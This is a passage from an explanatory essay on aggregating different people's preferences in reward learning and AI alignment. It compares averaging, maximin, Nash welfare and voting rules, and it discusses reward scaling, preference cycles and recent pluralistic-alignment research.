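The robot could follow the reward of whoever it is serving, and go left with A's parcels and right with B's. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) favour a version of this in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, with a separate policy for each group of people with similar priorities. This approach assumes that the robot knows whom it is serving and that nobody else minds, so it fails if one trip carries parcels for both A and B. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) mention another drawback in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research on language models. A system that adapts to each user may narrow the information people see and reinforce views they already hold.

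Averaging the two rewards gives 0.5 for each side and 0.6 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. This is the utilitarian rule, and it assumes that one unit of A's reward matters as much as one unit of B's. The economist John Harsanyi defended it by arguing that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would want the highest average.

Rawls thought that people who didn't know their place in society would instead protect whoever ended up worst off, although he was writing about income and opportunities rather than rewards. Chakraborty and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models in MaxMin-RLHF (2024). Their method learns one policy for all the groups it finds, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note. Protecting the worst off requires comparing how well off A and B are, as well as how much each would gain. A milder rule, Nash welfare, multiplies people's rewards together.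 Halpern and colleagues compare an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but for two people the products are 4 and 3, so Nash welfare favours the equal outcome.

A vote needs only each person's ranking of the options. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026), a jury of reward models, each fitted to one person, ranks a language model's possible answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman argues that people can inspect, debate and change an explicit rule, whereas training one reward on pooled data leaves the rule implicit in the fitted model. But a ranking doesn't record how strongly someone prefers an option, so a person who slightly prefers one option counts as much as a person whom the other would harm.

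The robot could also ask A and B what to do. They might agree to take turns, or one might give way after hearing why the other cares. Halpern and colleagues point to AI mediators, such as the Habermas machine, that help groups deliberate. Asking only works when people are available and have time to answer, and a driver approaching an obstacle rarely does. If A and B still disagree, the designer needs one of the other rules.

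### Why averaging isn't neutral

Optimal behaviour doesn't determine the scale of anyone's reward. If we multiply A's rewards by ten, she still goes left every time, but the averages become 5 for the left, 0.5 for the right and 3.3 for the detour. The robot then goes left, as A wants. Any multiplier above 1.5 has the same effect.

Adding a constant to A's rewards doesn't affect her behaviour either. The average rule still makes the same choice, but rules that compare how well off people are may not:

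| Change to A's recovered reward | Average | Worst-off | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| Multiply by 10 | Left | Detour | Detour |
| Add 1 | Detour | Right | Right |

Adding 1 makes A look well off whatever the robot does, so the last two rules favour B. Neither change would affect a vote.

An obvious remedy is to rescale each person's rewards so that their worst option is worth 0 and their best is worth 1, but the result can then depend on options the robot would never take. Suppose crashing is worth −4.5 to A and only −0.5 to B. With the crash included in the scale, A's rewards for left, right and detour become 1, 0.82 and 0.93, and B's become 0.33, 1 and 0.73. The average is now highest for right, A's least preferred of the three, because she dislikes crashing more than B does.

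A learner could instead infer the units from how reliably people choose. If it assumes β = 1 for everyone, it treats consistent choices as strong preferences. Suppose A and B have the rewards in the first table, but A is a practised operator with β = 10 and B is a clumsy one with β = 1. A goes left 98% of the time. B goes right 49% of the time, takes the detour 33% and goes left 18%. The learner recovers B's rewards correctly, apart from a constant, but makes A's ten times too large, so the average picks the left because A is better with the controls. If she never made a mistake, her best-fitting rewards would be infinite, and only a prior could stop her from outweighing everyone else.

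Consistency sometimes does reflect how much people care, as it does for C, who has no preference. But as with the beginner at the obstacle, we can't tell from the recordings whether B is clumsy or cares less than A.

### Second choices are missing from optimal demonstrations

The detour's value of 0.6 is also hard to infer from demonstrations. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone who always chooses option a over b and c. Her choices don't show whether she prefers b to c. Similarly, if A always goes left and B always goes right, their behaviour fits a detour worth 0.6 to both, but it also fits one worth 0.2. Averaging their rewards would favour the detour in the first case and going left or right in the second. Whether the average favours the detour therefore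 depends on the learner's prior or its rule for choosing among feasible rewards.

A pooled fit doesn't need these numbers because it ignores second choices. When each option has its own reward, the fit ranks options by their share of the passes. In effect, it counts first choices, weighted by how much data each person supplied. If one person like A makes 40 passes and three people like B make 10 each, a robot that maximises the pooled reward goes left. In longer tasks the weighting varies from state to state, as it did at the café on the canal.

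Less reliable demonstrators reveal something about their second choices. If A and B make equal numbers of passes with β = 0.5, the detour is the most common choice, at 33.8% against 33.1% for each side. At β = 1, the detour is less common than either side, at 32.9% against 33.6%. As with two routes, the pooled fit comes close to averaging rewards only when demonstrators choose erratically.

### What social choice theory adds

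Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Most of the results that Halpern and colleagues survey concern pairwise comparisons rather than demonstrations. In a pairwise comparison, a person chooses the better of two options. Developers commonly use these comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on a reward fitted to people's choices.

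The standard model for comparisons is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate reward for each option, the fit ranks options by their Borda scores. An option's Borda score is its average chance of winning against an alternative drawn at random. At the best fit, the score of option y satisfies

Borda(y) = average over alternatives z of σ( r(y) − r(z) )

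The right-hand side rises with r(y), so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward.

This can give a very different result from counting first choices. Suppose 45% of people are like A and 40% are like B. The other 15% like the detour best, and half of them put each side second. If everyone chooses optimally and supplies the same amount of data, common rules disagree:

| Rule | How it works | Winner |
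|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit to demonstrations | Counts first choices | Left, with 45% |
| Instant runoff | Repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first choices | Left, by 52.5% to 47.5% |
| Borda | Averages each option's share of the vote against the others | Detour, with 57.5% |
| Copeland | Counts the majority contests each option wins | Detour, which beats both sides |

Borda and pooling demonstrations both amount to fitting a single reward, but the demonstrations rank the detour last, while the comparisons Borda uses rank it first. Borda tends to favour options that many people find acceptable. Critics object that this rewards bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

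Adding near-duplicate options can also change which one wins. Suppose the left-hand path has two identical lanes, and the people like A divide evenly between them. Each lane gets 22.5% of first choices, so the right-hand path wins the count with 40%, although nobody's preferences have changed. The same can happen under Borda. Instant runoff resists exact duplicates. Freedman chose it as the main voting rule for that reason, since language models often produce several versions of the same answer.

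A fitted reward may contradict a preference that all the demonstrators share. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues (2024) that a reward with limited features can rank one option above another even though everyone prefers the second. The proof concerns comparisons, but the same thing happened with demonstrations in the position-only fit at the obstacle. Both A and B would rather go left than crash, yet the fit gave the left a lower reward than the middle.

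Halpern and colleagues also explain why choice rates alone can't identify the option with the highest average reward. Suppose 70% of people prefer the left by 1 unit and 30% prefer the right by 6, all with β = 1. About 51% of their choices go left, the same share as if everyone preferred the left by 0.05. But in the mixed population, the average reward is 1.1 units higher on the right. This result also applies to demonstrations with a single two-way choice, because such a choice is a comparison. Under some conditions, two comparisons per person can identify the mixture of preferences.

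A rule can still limit how much average reward it loses. Distortion is the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward the rule achieves, in the worst case that fits the data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the distortion of choosing the Borda winner grows at least in proportion to β and at most in proportion to β². When each person answers one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below about β/2 for large β. The guarantee gets worse as people become more consistent because their choices then reveal less about how much they care.

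Maximal lotteries achieve the β/2 limit. A maximal lottery picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other option, or mixture of options, beats the lottery on average in a vote. In the 45/40/15 example, it always picks the detour. But these bounds rely on everyone's rewards already being on a common scale, so they don't solve the problem of comparing A's units with B's.

### When no single reward fits

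Sometimes the pooled preferences form a cycle. For example, suppose three rankings of routes X, Y and Z are equally common in a population, X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. Two thirds of people then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. To fit these proportions, the reward for the more popular route in each pair would have to be log 2 higher. These three differences add up to 3 log 2, but reward differences around a cycle must add up to zero, so no reward can fit all three proportions.

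Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use proportions like these to show that richer features don't always improve a reward model. They divide the model's avoidable error into a part from features that can't distinguish options people treat differently and a part from disagreements that no single reward can fit. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second by exposing more circles. In tests on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. This error measures only how well the model fits comparisons. A lower error doesn't mean that the model treats people better, because coarse features can hide a circle without resolving anyone's disagreement.

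The same circle can appear in demonstrations if the available routes change. With all three routes open, each person takes her favourite, so each route gets a third of the trips and equal rewards fit perfectly. Two thirds of the trips use X when roadworks close Z, Y when they close X, and Z when they close Y. No single reward fits all of these days, even though each person always follows the same ranking.

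### Learning people's value systems

Comparing people might be easier if their rewards had the same components. In their work on individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same named values, such as efficiency and comfort. Their algorithm first learns a reward function for each value from people's judgements of how much better one trajectory serves that value than another. They call these learned functions a grounding. The algorithm then uses maximum entropy IRL to infer each person's weights from their behaviour. The weighted sum ranks trajectories, and this ranking is the person's value system.

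This approach assumes that people broadly agree on what each value means. It also leaves open the units for each value, and "efficiency matters twice as much" has no fixed meaning without them. In one example, a route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. Someone who gives efficiency twice the weight gets totals of −5.6 for the city centre and −5.4 for the highway, so she prefers the highway. If we measured time in units half as long, the efficiency scores would double and the totals would be −9.2 and −9.6, so the same weights would favour the city centre.

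The first test simulated firefighters who balanced professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). The algorithm recovered all six pairs of weights to within about 0.002. The second test used a map of Shanghai with 714 road segments and simulated travellers who cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The algorithm reproduced every traveller's routes but not always their weights. For a traveller with weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, it returned about 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that faster roads also tend to save fuel, so different weights lead to the same routes. The firefighters' weights were probably also easier to recover because the firefighters sometimes took actions other than their best one, whereas the travellers always took their best route.

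In both tests, the learner received the exact frequencies with which each simulated policy visited states and took actions. A limited sample of recordings would probably give less accurate weights. A mistake like the one for the Shanghai traveller is harmless while he drives on the same roads, but it would matter if a city averaged its residents' weights to plan new roads, because he would count as caring about sustainability when he didn't.

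The work on societies uses pairwise comparisons instead of demonstrations. People report which of two trajectories they prefer overall and which better serves each value. The algorithm groups people by how much weight they give each value and learns a policy for each group, collecting more comparisons as the policies improve. The table compares it with an earlier method that learns several objectives from preferences but wasn't designed to find groups. "Agreement" is how often a group's value system matched its members' preferences on comparisons held back for testing.

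| Task | Simulated people | True value systems | Groups found | Agreement | Earlier method's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting | 15 | 5 | 4 or 5 | 96.8% | 92.2% |
| Driving | 28 | 14 | 4 to 6 | 90.8% | 89.0% |

In some runs, two groups had different preferences but the same policy. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list this as a limitation, but it makes choosing an action easier, because there is no need to aggregate the preferences of people who want the same behaviour. In the firefighting task, only 47% of the groups' policies were among the best possible trade-offs between the two values, although most of the others were close.

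### One compromise reward or several

The best argument for a single compromise reward is that returns are linear in the reward. If d is a policy's occupancy measure, then

½ (R_A · d) + ½ (R_B · d) = ½ (R_A + R_B) · d

If we accept averaging as the right rule and have put the two demonstrators' rewards on a common scale, we can average the rewards and discard the originals. The averaged reward gives the correct average in any new environment. This doesn't justify fitting a single reward to the pooled demonstrations, because that averages the demonstrators' choices rather than their rewards.

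There are also practical arguments for a compromise reward. A robot with one reward is easier for bystanders to predict, and when people's rewards differ only slightly, as with Noothigattu and colleagues' like-minded teachers, a compromise may leave each person little worse off. Pooling helps when each person supplies only a few demonstrations. A compromise can also lead the robot to an option that nobody demonstrated, such as the detour. The detour gives A and B 0.6 each, while choosing a side by coin toss gives each 0.5 on average.

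But a designer who rejects the average rule needs information that averaging discards. If the detour closes, the averaged reward is the same as C's, 0.5 on each side. A robot that maximises it might go left every day, which gives A 1 and B 0 each day. Alternating between the sides would give each of them an average of 0.5 per day. The averaged reward ranks these two plans equally, so it gives the robot no reason to alternate. Halpern and colleagues warn that training a policy to maximise a learned reward can also amplify majority views.

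Freedman objects to a fixed compromise because people's values change. The proposed system keeps a small set of shared reward components and adds new people to the jury by fitting their weights from a modest number of comparisons. In a proof of concept with simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, both the choice of jurors and the voting rule could substantially change the result. The choice of jurors is therefore political as well as technical, but at least the people affected can see who the jurors are and object.

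A designer who keeps A's and B's rewards separate can still use one robot for both. The designer can average the rewards for today's delivery and change the weights tomorrow if B complains.
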